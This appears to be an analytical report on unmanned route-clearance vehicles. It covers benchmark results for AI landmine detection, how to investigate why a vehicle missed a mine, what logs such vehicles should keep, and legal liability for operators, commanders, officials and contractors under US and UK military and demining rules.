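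Small tests can produce high scores. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) tested software for finding the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that aircraft scatter over wide areas, on images from a drone camera that records 272 bands of light. The best method had an area under the curve of 0.989 out of 1, a standard measure of the chance that a random mine pixel scores higher than a random background pixel. But the test area contained only two mines, and finding both would show with 95 percent confidence only that a method finds more than 22 percent of such mines.

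The score can also stay high despite many false alarms, because there are so many background pixels. Over a larger area, the same method scored 0.998 on that measure but only 0.163 out of 1 on average precision, which falls when the method ranks harmless pixels above mines. Some of the worst false alarms came from markers the survey team had placed on the ground.

Testing the supervisor along with the software requires a long stretch of road. Talbott and colleagues buried a target every 5 metres, which is sensible for a radar test, but a supervisor on such a lane would expect a mine every few seconds and would perform better than on patrol. At one device every 2 kilometres, as in the worked example, a test with 29 hazards requires 58 kilometres of road, and one with 299 requires almost 600. The longer test would also use nearly three times as many devices as the Kandahar company found or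 hit. An army could realistically run the shorter test before a deployment, but it would have to infer any detection rate close to 99 percent from tests of the separate parts.

### What AI detectors found in 2025 and 2026

In the most informative recent tests, researchers train detection software on images from one place and try it on images from another. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 versions on Italian images of two kinds of mine, all replicas or inert, lying in view on grass and gravel. All 35 did worse on images from the United States.

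In a second study, Binghamton University researchers used software to look for PFM-1 mines in drone photographs. *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports even larger drops on photographs that the researchers had collected separately. The table gives the share of mines the software found in each case.

| Software | Familiar images | Images from a separate collection |
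| --- | --- | --- |
| Lekhak and colleagues, best on familiar images | 84.7% | 39.7% |
| Lekhak and colleagues, best on new images | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Binghamton, trained on PFM-1 images only | 93% | 24% |
| Binghamton, trained on everyday objects as well | 85% | 14% |

In the Lekhak group's test, the version of the software that did best on Italian images found only 40 percent of the American mines, while a slower and much larger version found two thirds. An army that chose its software by the first column, the Italian results, would choose badly. Larger versions did not consistently do better, so size alone does not explain the difference.

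The choice of thresholds may explain part of each drop. Lekhak and colleagues chose the thresholds that best balanced misses and false alarms on the Italian images and kept them for the American ones. With lower thresholds, the software would have found more of the mines and raised more false alarms. They recommend choosing thresholds according to the risk in the field, and say that their results don't support using camera software alone to declare an area safe.

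The labels used to score detection software can also be wrong. The Lekhak group found that the names of the two mine types were swapped in the American pictures in the original image collection. Correcting them raised the average accuracy score of one family of software by about 25 percentage points, with no change to the software. The Binghamton software was slightly better at spotting plastic replicas than real inert mines. The researchers suspect that it had learned to rely on imperfect paint on the replicas, or that the training mark cut into the real mines affected the result. Tests with replicas may therefore overstate the detection rate for real mines.

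These were all mines that a camera could see. Buried ones are harder to detect. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) tested nine types of sensor in Oklahoma, where the Demining Research Community had placed 150 mines and other munitions at various depths in its test field. Ordinary colour photographs showed 94.8 percent of the surface items. Handheld metal detectors and magnetometers detected more than 95 percent of iron-bearing items but less than 10 percent of plastic ones. Only ground-penetrating radar could detect buried plastic, and it found 55.6 percent from a cart and 18.2 percent from a drone. The cart result is the better guide to how a ground vehicle would perform, and it limits what any software can do, because software can't flag a mine that leaves no trace in the data.

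Software for reading such data is also immature. *HoloMine* (2025) presents a synthetic collection of radar images of buried mines and clutter. The best software scored 69 percent on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, which the paper calls unsatisfactory for landmine detection.

The British Army's 2026 trial in Essex is closer to military use. Over several weeks, soldiers used drones and AI tools to look for dozens of replica mines and munitions on varied ground. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* calls the trial a success and says engineers could quickly retrain the software for new threats, but it gives no detection rate. New Atlas' *AI-powered drones make mine clearing faster and safer* says the technical details are classified.

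The worked example's assumption that software flags 90 percent of devices therefore looks optimistic for a road unlike those in its training data. If the software flagged 67.5 percent, as the best software did in the American images, the supervised vehicle would miss 3.6 of the 10 devices. At 39.7 percent it would miss 6.2, and the supervisor would receive no alarm for 6 of them. A vehicle photographs the same mine many times as it approaches, so it has more chances to detect it than a single picture gives, but grass that covers the mine in one frame probably covers it in the next. The operator's 80 percent is no better established, and it equals the best rate that Oates gave for soldiers on foot with a dog. If the operator found only half of the devices, she would miss five.

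## Finding out why a hazard was missed

To find out why a vehicle missed a particular mine, an investigator has to work out what the sensors recorded, what the software did with the data and what the person at the screen saw, because an average miss rate can't explain an individual miss.

There seems to be no public report of an investigation into a miss by an unmanned search vehicle. Even ordinary demining accidents are hard to study. According to *Accidents and field medical provision*, states rarely share details of accidents involving their own employees, national laws often restrict access to military and police reports, and demining organisations frequently fail to comply with the international reporting rule. The closest case is probably one in *Global SOPs Chap 8 Mechanical demining*, in which a remotely controlled clearance machine exposed or set off some anti-tank mines but left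 all the smaller anti-personnel mines behind. This case shows the limits of a machine built to disturb the ground, but provides little evidence about software or operators.

Humanitarian deminers have published more. The Database of Demining Accidents (DDAS) holds over 800 reports, and its *Missed-mine accident/incident* lists those from ground already searched and supposedly cleared. In one, a truck's front wheel set off an anti-tank mine on a dirt road in Afghanistan (DDAS, 1997). These reports show what investigators tend to lack, though they don't test a method for investigating unmanned vehicles.

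### From the crater back to the recording

The investigator should secure the vehicle's logs before anyone uses it again. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes that every robot carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, to store time-stamped sensor inputs, motor commands and internal status. Such recorders keep only the most recent data. Flight recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours, and car recorders may hold as little as 30 seconds. Either limit could be too short for route clearance, because a truck may hit a missed mine days after the search. A clearance team would need to copy each day's recording to permanent storage.

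The Cambodian Mine Action Authority's *Reporting and investigation of demining incidents* (2005) requires demining organisations to photograph the incident site immediately and preserve it until the investigators release it. The organisations must also hand over the original worksite records, training records and radio log. An army may want to reopen the road within the hour, so its soldiers would have to measure and photograph the crater quickly.

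IMAS 10.60, the international demining standard on accident investigation, requires the team on site to report within minutes, its organisation to send a strictly factual report within 24 hours, and a lead investigator to complete a detailed report within ten days (Evans, *International Mine Action Standard 10.60*). The previous edition let a formal investigation wait until after the ten-day report, when investigators would have had little chance of using evidence from the scene.

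Next, the investigator compares the crater's position with the strip of ground the detector covered. The Husky's radar is 3.2 metres wide, so it reaches 1.6 metres to either side of the vehicle's centre line. A crater 1.9 metres from that line appears to be outside the strip, but if the recorded path could be wrong by half a metre, the crater may have been inside it.

An accident in Sudan in 2011 left the investigator with a similar problem. A driver took a replacement fuse to a broken-down flail, a machine that beats the ground to break up or set off mines. As he reversed out, he strayed about a metre from the cleared lane, hit an anti-tank mine and lost a foot. According to the demining group's own report, reproduced in DDAS (2013), the mine was in a strip that the flail had skipped between two of its lanes. Deminers had searched only part of the flailed ground by hand, and nobody had marked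 the boundaries, so the investigator couldn't confirm that the mine was outside the hand-searched part. An accurate digital map of both searches would probably have settled the question.

The investigator also has to establish whether the mine was there when the vehicle passed. The vehicle's safe passage is weak evidence that it wasn't, because the Sudanese mine, a PRB-M3, needs about 250 kilograms of pressure to set it off. A light UGV could roll over one that a truck would detonate. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* has a flowchart for explosions on released land that separates new contamination from a failure to follow the clearance standard. A mine may also have been missed because it was hard to detect, without anyone breaking a rule.

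Old sensor data are often the best evidence. A radar reflection at the crater's position, recorded before the explosion, suggests that something was already buried there. An empty trace is harder to interpret. Suppose the investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that someone laid a plastic mine before or after the search. If the radar would have shown such a mine 55.6 percent of the time, the rate for a cart-mounted radar in the Oklahoma tests, the chance that someone laid it afterwards rises to:

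0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.444) = 69 percent

For a detector that finds 95 percent of metal mines, the same calculation gives 95 percent. An empty trace is therefore good evidence only if the detector was good at finding that type of mine in that soil.

IMAS 10.60 recommends standard wording for such judgements: "possible" means 40 to 60 percent, "likely" 75 to 90 percent and "certain" more than 90 percent. The 69 percent in the example falls in the gap between "possible" and "likely". Evans says a future revision might close such gaps. An investigator would do better to give the number and the assumptions behind it.

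Finally, the investigator reruns the raw data through the same software, with the same settings, to check whether the software should have raised an alarm. The investigator also plays back the screen recording to check what the person could see, which may be much less than the vehicle's camera captured because the radio link compresses and drops images.

An investigator who knows where the crater is will find the loose soil in the video almost at once. The demining standard now has a short section on cognitive bias, which clearly applies here. A fairer test would be to show the clip to several other operators, mixed with clips of ordinary road, without telling them that anything exploded.

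### Six kinds of miss

The investigator can use this evidence to look for the first point in the search where the hazard was missed. The table shows whose judgement decided the outcome at that point, though that person isn't necessarily to blame.

| Kind of miss | Deciding judgement under teleoperation | Deciding judgement under supervisory autonomy | Record that would prove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
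| **Not covered:** the detector never passed over the spot | Operator, who steered, or whoever planned the route | Whoever approved the route or the steering software | Detector's path, its likely error and the crater's position |
| **No usable signal:** nothing stood out from the background | Whoever chose that sensor and speed for that road | The same | Raw sensor data, and a test with the same mine in similar soil |
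| **Not flagged:** the software's score was below the alarm threshold | Whoever set the threshold, if the operator relied on alarms | Whoever approved the threshold | Raw data, software version and threshold |
| **Not noticed:** the alarm or the hazard was on the screen | Operator drove on, without judging the hazard itself | Supervisor let the vehicle continue, without judging the hazard itself | Screen recording, commands and the person's own account |
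| **Dismissed:** the person noticed it and judged it harmless | Operator | Supervisor | Her logged response, or commands that show a closer look |
| **Laid afterwards:** the hazard was not there during the search | Commander, who decided how long the route stayed open | The same | Later images of undisturbed ground, or surveillance footage |

The table includes "laid afterwards", though it isn't strictly a miss, because the explosion looks the same and a team that wants to protect its reputation has reason to prefer this explanation.

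"No usable signal" and "not flagged" can be hard to distinguish, because almost any reflection would raise an alarm at a low enough threshold. A practical test is whether a lower threshold would have flagged the mine without producing more false alarms than the team could handle. If so, the choice of threshold caused the miss. If not, the investigator should ask why the army relied on that sensor on that road. The PRB-M3's fuse contains only one gram of metal, so a team using a metal detector on metal-strewn ground would probably have missed the mine at any workable threshold.

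A teleoperated vehicle without detection software can't have a "not flagged" miss. If its camera captures the hazard but a poor radio link ruins the picture, the miss counts as "no usable signal", because the operator, the only person who could judge it, received nothing useful.

Finding where the miss occurred identifies only what IMAS 10.60 calls the immediate cause, such as a person's behaviour or the conditions at the site. Under the 2020 edition, investigators should also look for underlying causes in management and organisation. For a hazard that an operator didn't notice, these might include an order to drive at 20 km/h or the decision to have one soldier both drive and search. The DDAS analysis of the Sudanese accident attributes the primary cause to the field managers, who allowed work without the required markings, and the secondary cause to the UN inspectors who should have checked.

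The standard doesn't yet fit machines very well. Evans notes that equipment falls under "worksite conditions" and suggests a separate category for it. Until that happens, an investigator could record a badly chosen alarm threshold under the same heading as wet ground.

### The minimum record

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, offer a draft open standard for recording a robot's sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. They wrote it for social robots, which interact with people, but a search vehicle needs the same information. For a missed hazard, the investigator also has to reconstruct what the human could see and do. At a minimum, the record should contain:

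| Record | What the investigator can establish with it |
| --- | --- |
| Raw sensor data, with time and position | Whether the detector covered the spot and received a signal |
| Software version | Which program to use when rerunning the data |
| Alarm threshold, and who changed it and when | Whether the software should have raised an alarm, and who chose the setting |
| Screen contents | What the person had in front of her |
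| Commands, including camera movements and responses to alarms | What she did, and sometimes what she had noticed |
| Link quality | Whether pictures and commands arrived late or not at all |
| Handovers of control | Whether a person or software was driving at that moment |

All these records need a common clock. At 20 km/h, a two-second difference between the vehicle's clock and the control station's would make each of the operator's commands appear about 11 metres from where the vehicle was when she gave it.

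Teams sometimes save the commands without the video, since commands take up almost no storage. A command log for a teleoperated vehicle might show that the operator drove steadily over the mine at 4 km/h, but not whether loose soil was visible on her screen, the picture had frozen or she was looking at something else. Only she could tell investigators, and she may misremember an ordinary stretch of road from hours earlier.

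Keeping the video would not be expensive. At the 3 million bits per second that the Idaho laboratory's robot used, 12 hours of video takes up about 16 gigabytes, so three months of daily 12-hour searches would fit on a 2-terabyte drive. Raw radar data may take up more space.

A supervised vehicle usually produces a fuller log, which can give a false impression of what the supervisor knew. Suppose the log shows that an alarm appeared at 07:40:12 and closed at 07:40:24. The supervisor may have studied the radar trace for 12 seconds and dismissed the alarm. Or she may have been watching another vehicle while the software closed the alarm and the vehicle drove on. The log should at least record whether the supervisor or the software closed it. Even if she closed it herself, she may have done so out of habit after a hundred false alarms.

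Eye tracking would narrow this down, although people can look straight at something without noticing it. It would be simpler to make the vehicle halt at every alarm until the supervisor marks the spot as a hazard or gives a short reason for continuing. This would slow clearance, but very few alarms would go unnoticed without a record.

Investigators also need testimony. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident involving a volunteer wearing a powered frame that supports the arms. Other volunteers investigated it by interviewing the wearer and the witnesses and comparing their accounts with the robot's log. An army could rehearse a missed mine in the same way to find out which records it lacks before it needs them for a real investigation.

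### A truck hits a mine on a cleared road

Suppose an 800-kilogram UGV searches a dirt road at 4 km/h with a 3.2-metre radar and passes a culvert at 07:40. At 10:00 the commander declares the route clear. At 13:10 a truck sets off a plastic anti-tank mine beside the culvert. Each of the UGV's four wheels carries about 200 kilograms, so the vehicle could have rolled over the mine without setting it off.

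The centre of the crater is 0.9 metres from the centre line of the vehicle's recorded path. Even if that path is wrong by half a metre, the radar covered the spot. The raw data contain a faint reflection there, and the vehicle's video shows a patch of loose soil, so somebody probably buried the mine before 07:40. Up to this point, the investigation is the same under both methods.

Now suppose the vehicle was teleoperated and had no detection software. The recording of the operator's screen shows the loose soil clearly for 18 seconds. If she kept a steady speed and never turned the camera, she probably didn't notice it. If she stopped, turned the camera towards the patch and then drove on, she noticed it and judged it harmless. The investigator would then ask her why, and whether her training had covered soil like this. If the picture had instead been frozen for most of that time, she would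 have had no fair chance to see the patch, and the investigator would ask why the unit's rules allowed the vehicle to keep moving.

Under supervisory autonomy, the investigator reruns the radar data and gets a score of 0.42, below the alarm threshold of 0.50, so the software raised no alarm. According to the change log, an engineer officer had raised the threshold from 0.40 three weeks earlier, after complaints about false alarms. At the old setting, the vehicle would have halted in front of the mine. The loose soil was also on the supervisor's camera feed, but the screen recording shows that she had covered the feed by enlarging the map to check the route ahead.

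This miss is "not flagged", and the officer made the deciding judgement. The supervisor could still have prevented it, so the report should also mention the covered camera feed. Whether the officer chose badly can't be judged from one explosion, because the higher threshold may even have reduced the total number of misses, as in the 20-kilometre example. To find out, the investigator would need to rerun the recordings of other known devices at both settings.

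Without the change log, the investigation would probably have stopped at the supervisor, because hers would have been the only name in the record.

### Learning from a miss and assigning fault

An investigator may want to prevent another missed hazard or to establish who was at fault for this one. The evidence is largely the same either way, but witnesses' reasons to talk depend on the investigation's purpose.

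Investigations under the demining standards are meant for prevention. The Cambodian standard, which follows the international one, states that its investigation is neither criminal nor meant to help assess an insurance claim, so it encourages employees to give complete and accurate information. Lebanon's version, LMAC's *NMAS 10.60 Safety & Occupational Health (S&OH)* (2023), states that the main purpose is to identify causes and "not to apportion blame".

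The U.S. Army's Regulation 15-6 covers administrative investigations. Because these can find a soldier at fault, the regulation includes protections against unfairness. Each investigation must have a legal adviser. A person may not appoint an investigation if they are likely to become a witness, are biased for or against a potential subject, or have a conflict of interest in the outcome. In the culvert case, this should rule out the commander who declared the route clear, since the investigator would want to ask what evidence that decision was based on.

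IMAS 10.60 grades investigations by their independence. The organisation can investigate itself, or the national mine action authority or a fully independent party can investigate. After a death or serious injury, either of the latter two is preferred. In Sudan, a manager from another team in the same organisation finished his work at the site within three hours of arriving. DDAS still describes the result as unusually thorough and transparent, so an internal investigation isn't always a cover-up. Software makes independence harder to achieve, because the people best able to rerun a detection program may work for the company that sold it.

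Prevention and blame are also less separate than the standards suggest, and a deminer who knows this might well choose his words carefully when talking to investigators. Gates (2021), in *Accident Response to Mitigate Risk*, describes a US State Department panel that reviews accidents in the demining projects it funds. Its chair says the panel isn't there to punish anyone, yet one of its first tasks is to decide whether the accident involved a breach of the grant's terms. GICHD reports that Lebanon assigns liability only after an independent investigation has found misconduct or a departure from the land release process. DDAS praises the Sudanese report for its self-criticism but expresses regret that it didn't recommend disciplining the field managers.

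Gates says that fear of retribution lowers the quality of accident reports. This would be especially damaging if nobody recorded a teleoperated vehicle's screen, because the operator's account would then be most of the evidence. With a supervised vehicle, the same fear might affect the officer who set the threshold or the engineers who tested it.

An army could let both investigations use the same logs but keep statements made to the safety investigator out of any disciplinary case. A soldier who had stopped reading the alarms could then admit it without the admission being used to discipline her. But a disciplinary investigator might never learn of a serious failing, which a dead driver's family would find hard to accept.

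Misses that hurt nobody are easier to discuss openly. The Cambodian standard requires a report and an investigation whenever someone finds a mine in ground recorded as cleared, whether or not it caused harm. Under a similar rule in route clearance, when a later patrol finds an old device, someone would review the recording of the earlier search and work out why the vehicle passed it. The supervisor would then learn about some of her misses before a truck hit the device.

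## Duties and liability under military and demining rules

In the culvert case, an engineer officer raised the alarm threshold, a supervisor covered her camera feed and a commander opened the road. Rules older than unmanned vehicles mostly determine whether the Army can punish any of them and whether the truck's driver can claim compensation. The best-known American policy on military autonomy probably doesn't apply to the search vehicle.

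### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It excludes unarmed platforms, whether a person or software drives them, and any system that isn't a weapon, so it doesn't cover a teleoperated or supervised vehicle that only looks for mines.

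This makes some sense, because the directive is meant to stop weapons from attacking the wrong target, and a search vehicle that drives over a mine without reporting it hasn't attacked anyone. Most of the directive would do little to prevent a missed mine, but its testing rules would be useful. They require new testing when an armed system's software changes, and someone must monitor whether a new environment calls for more. A similar rule would be useful for the Army's new detection payload, which can take new algorithms at any time.

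A truck that carries a line charge is a harder case, but the directive probably covers it. The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines a "weapon system" as one or more weapons together with whatever is needed to use them, so the truck's status depends on whether a line charge is a weapon. That is debatable, because engineers fire it to clear ground. A line charge also resembles the unguided munitions that the directive excludes, but that exclusion probably doesn't extend to the vehicle. If it did, it would also exclude a robot with an ordinary machine gun, since bullets are unguided, and the directive expressly covers armed platforms.

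Being covered by the directive may not change much. Its strictest requirement is a senior review, in which three top officials approve a weapon before formal development and three approve it again before fielding, but most breaching vehicles would not need one. The entries below are interpretations of the directive's text, and a Pentagon lawyer might dispute the second and third.

| Vehicle | Inside the directive? | Senior review? |
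| --- | --- | --- |
| Unarmed search vehicle, under either method | No | No |
| Truck that fires a line charge where and when a soldier orders | Probably | No, because a person selects the target |
| Robot that finds individual mines and blows them up without asking | Probably | Yes |
| Anti-drone turret that fires only at drones a person has selected | Yes | No |
| Turret that selects and shoots drones itself, under supervision, to protect an unmanned truck | Yes | No, because defending unmanned vehicles is exempt |

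The directive may have changed since. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and for a yearly review of the directive. There seems to have been no public report of an update by early December, so the contents of any update are unknown. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, as it did with new targeting doctrine it approved in April, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Congress should know either way, because the secretary must notify its defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service.

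A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could put American troops at risk, and asked what would offset any cut in testing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition that would treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This might cover detection software that triggers a demolition charge, but it would still exclude a vehicle that only searches, because no part of that system delivers force.

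### The operator and the supervisor

Ordinary military law applies to the soldier remotely operating or supervising the vehicle. The most likely charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors must prove that she had a duty, that she knew or reasonably should have known about it, and that she failed to perform it wilfully, through neglect or through inexcusable inefficiency. The duty can come from an order, a regulation or the unit's standing procedures.

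The *Manual for Courts-Martial* treats ineptitude as a defence, giving the example of a recruit who tries hard on the rifle range and still fails to qualify. A supervisor who was watching the video but didn't recognise a patch of soil as a hazard could raise a similar defence.

A remote operator would usually breach her duty by doing something, such as exceeding the ordered speed or driving on after the video froze, and the command log should show it. A supervisor's breach would more often be a failure to act, which is harder to prove unless somebody wrote down her duties.

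If the unit's procedures told the supervisor in the culvert case to keep her camera feed visible, covering the feed looks like neglect. If they didn't, prosecutors would have to show that a reasonably careful soldier would still have kept it visible. Her lawyer could cite the Army's convoy experiment, in which people watched the UGV's camera for less than 9 percent of the mission.

The maximum sentence for negligent dereliction is three months' confinement, or 18 months if it leads to death or grievous bodily harm. Wilful dereliction with the same result carries a maximum of two years. A written reprimand is a more likely outcome for a missed mine. It can end a career, and it doesn't require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

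In 2017 the Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had shifted steering from one touch-screen console to another without realising it, and believed they had lost control of the rudder. The Navy prosecuted the captain and a chief petty officer, and both pleaded guilty to dereliction. The chief petty officer had failed to ensure that sailors were properly trained on the consoles. If an army put a soldier in charge of a search vehicle after a morning's instruction, her trainers could be prosecuted in the same way.

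### The commander

"Command responsibility" has two meanings, and the one in the law of war rarely applies to a missed hazard. Under it, a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' war crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them, but overlooking an enemy mine isn't a war crime.

The Army's everyday meaning is broader. A commander answers for everything her unit does or fails to do. She can delegate the search to a platoon, and the platoon can leave part of it to software, but she still has to explain the result. If a truck hits a mine, though, a court-martial would need to find neglect on her own part to convict her of an offence.

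The rules on risk acceptance help to define neglect. Army risk management requires commanders to identify hazards, decide how to control them and rate the remaining risk from low to extremely high. The higher the rating, the more senior the person who must accept the risk. If a commander is authorised to accept a medium risk, rates the road honestly and opens it, she has done her job even if a truck is destroyed. She is open to a charge of neglect if the risk was high and she called it medium to avoid asking her superior.

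With a teleoperated vehicle, a commander might breach her duty by ordering a search at 20 km/h with one soldier both driving and watching, which would leave the soldier about half a second to notice disturbed soil. With a supervised vehicle, the breach is more likely to be a failure to ask. She may have opened the road without finding out that the detection threshold had gone up, or that nobody had tested the software on that kind of ground. This is hard to call neglect if her staff never told her that the threshold could change. Adding a line for the threshold to the risk assessment form would remove that excuse.

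A superior can also relieve a commander because he has lost confidence in her, without finding that she broke a rule.

The June memorandum mentions commanders' accountability, but in a passage about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not obviously add to the duties a commander already has to the people who drive on her roads.

### Whoever approved the system

The engineers and officials who approve a vehicle work under the safety standard MIL-STD-882E, which grades software by how much control it has over something dangerous. Detection software that only advises a teleoperator would probably count as "influential". If a supervised vehicle keeps driving whenever the same software raises no alert, the software belongs in one of the two highest categories, "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous".

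The category determines how much work the engineers must do. Where a failure could kill, software in the two highest categories needs analysis down to its code. For influential software, the analysis can stop at the requirements and the overall architecture. Both need thorough safety testing. An official who approves a detector for teleoperation and later lets units use it under supervision, without repeating the analysis, has therefore skipped a step. (For a trained neural network, reading the code says little about which mines it will find, so the testing probably matters more.)

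One could reasonably argue that the standard concerns accidents, whereas an enemy laid this mine on purpose, so a missed mine is a performance shortfall that belongs in the contract's detection requirements. The safety review could then leave out the most important failure of a search vehicle unless somebody deliberately includes it.

Under Pentagon acquisition policy, a programme manager can accept a medium or low safety risk, but only a more senior official can accept a serious or high one. An official might breach this duty by accepting a risk beyond her authority or by ignoring a bad test result. Military officers can face a charge of dereliction, and civilian officials can lose their jobs. The federal Westfall Act protects both from personal lawsuits over negligence in their official work.

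The rules specific to AI are less binding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI come from a 2021 memo, which the review's director said isn't a department instruction. Of ten officials working on ten AI projects, four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample was small, ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring after deployment is how an army would learn that its detector was missing a new type of bomb.

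Since September 2026, a newer and stronger instruction has made developers fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes for them, and has required a person to review and approve any such change to a safety-critical function. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. If the instruction covers software in ground vehicles, an investigator would have some of the evidence already recorded.

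Identifying who approved a system may also become easier. The Army's October guidance creates a single acquisition executive for autonomy with centralised authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The same guidance calls for faster fielding, so that executive will be under pressure to approve systems.

### Why an injured soldier can seldom sue the government

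Suppose the driver of the truck was an American soldier who lost a leg. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court held that soldiers can't use it for injuries "incident to service". One claim in that case came from the family of a soldier who died in a barracks fire, which they blamed on a defective heating plant. An injury suffered while driving a supply truck down a military road is clearly incident to service, so the rule would bar the driver's claim too.

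The Court reasoned partly that soldiers already receive benefits without having to prove fault. Later decisions put more weight on discipline, because civilian judges would be second-guessing orders at trial. In the culvert case, a judge would have to ask whether an officer was right to raise a threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 during an operation.

Critics have attacked *Feres* for decades, but overturning it would probably not help this driver. A soldier hurt on a training range in Texas would have more to gain, because the 1946 act has separate exceptions for combatant activities in wartime, for injuries in foreign countries and for policy judgements left to officials' discretion.

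Soldiers can still sue over some injuries unconnected with their service, and since 2019 they have been able to file administrative claims for malpractice by military doctors. If neither exception applied, the driver would rely on medical care and disability payments. If he had died, his family would have received a death gratuity of $100,000, among other benefits. These rules apply regardless of how the search vehicle was controlled.

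A local civilian driver would be no better off. The Foreign Claims Act covers some harm that American forces cause abroad but excludes combat, so his only recourse might be a discretionary condolence payment from the Army. Neither driver could sue for a breach of the June memorandum, because its last clause rules out any enforceable right against the government.

### The manufacturer's shield

*Feres* doesn't protect the company that built the vehicle. The driver can sue it under state law for a defective design, and the company will probably answer with *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after a crash off Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor escapes liability for a design if three conditions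 hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The defence suits a teleoperated vehicle fairly well. If the Army approved drawings that put the camera too low to show the roadside, the Army chose the camera's position as much as the company did.

The defence fits detection software less well. An army may specify only a result, such as flagging 90 percent of mines, and leave the training data and the model to the company. It is doubtful that this counts as a reasonably precise specification of the design. The duty to warn could matter even more. The detectors in recent tests did much worse on images from new places, and a company that saw such a drop in its own tests and did not tell the army would lose the defence.

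Software updates are another weak point, since the Army may have approved only an earlier version. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Army enforces this, it will know what software its vehicles are running, and its approval of each update may help the company in court.

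The Supreme Court returned to the subject on 22 April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, ruling six to three that a negligence suit against Fluor, a military contractor, could go ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor ... Are Not Preempted* (2026) describes the case. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist, was severely injured in a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for Fluor, and Hencely sued the company under South Carolina law. An appeals court had blocked the suit.

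The Court rejected Fluor's three arguments for federal protection, which were based on the Constitution, the combatant activities exception and *Boyle*, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*. It did so because Hencely complained of the company's own conduct, which the military had not authorised and which even went against its instructions. The ruling did not decide whether Fluor was negligent.

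For route clearance, this matters most where a contractor supplies the people as well as the vehicle. Suppose the Army orders the contractor's supervisor to keep the camera feed visible, but she covers it with the map. After *Hencely*, the company can't escape a suit just because she did this in a war zone. If the Army itself had ordered the 0.50 threshold, the company would have a much better defence.

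Many real cases would fall between these. Suppose the Army allowed any threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 and the contractor chose 0.50 to save time. The law firm Bracewell (2026) quotes the Court's test as whether the government "required or authorized" the action, and in a sense the Army did authorise this choice. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* summarises *Boyle* more narrowly, as covering only what the government directed the contractor to do. On that reading, a free choice within a permitted range gets no protection, so a contractor would be safer with the exact threshold in writing.

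A contractor held liable can't make the government reimburse it either. In *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court refused to let a supplier recover from the United States what it might owe an injured serviceman.

### British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies across defence, so it covers the AI in a search vehicle whether or not the vehicle is armed. It calls for Responsible AI Senior Officers, so a named person should answer for how an organisation uses AI. A supervised search vehicle would fall under these rules, while a teleoperated vehicle with no AI would come under ordinary equipment safety rules instead.

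British soldiers also have a better chance in court. *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) included claims over soldiers killed by roadside bombs in Iraq while travelling in lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers. The ministry relied on combat immunity, which protects decisions made in battle. By four votes to three, the UK Supreme Court refused to extend that immunity automatically to earlier decisions about equipment and training, and let the claims proceed. The ministry later apologised and settled with families of soldiers killed in the vehicles.

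On this reasoning, a British court would probably not examine an operator's split-second choice under fire, but it might examine how the ministry tested a detector and set its threshold months earlier. Replacing teleoperation with supervision shifts more of the important decisions to that earlier period, which a court can examine. A 2021 act generally bars injury claims from overseas operations after six years.

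### Humanitarian demining and the handover to the state

Humanitarian deminers work under the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), which are not binding by themselves but become so when a country writes them into its national standards or a donor puts them in a contract. A demining organisation that breaks them can lose its accreditation or have to clear the land again at its own expense. It may also face a claim from anyone hurt.

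The central test in the land release standard is whether the organisation made "all reasonable effort". It has done so when committing more resources would be unreasonable in relation to the expected results. The test therefore concerns the quality of the work, and a mine found later doesn't by itself prove a breach.

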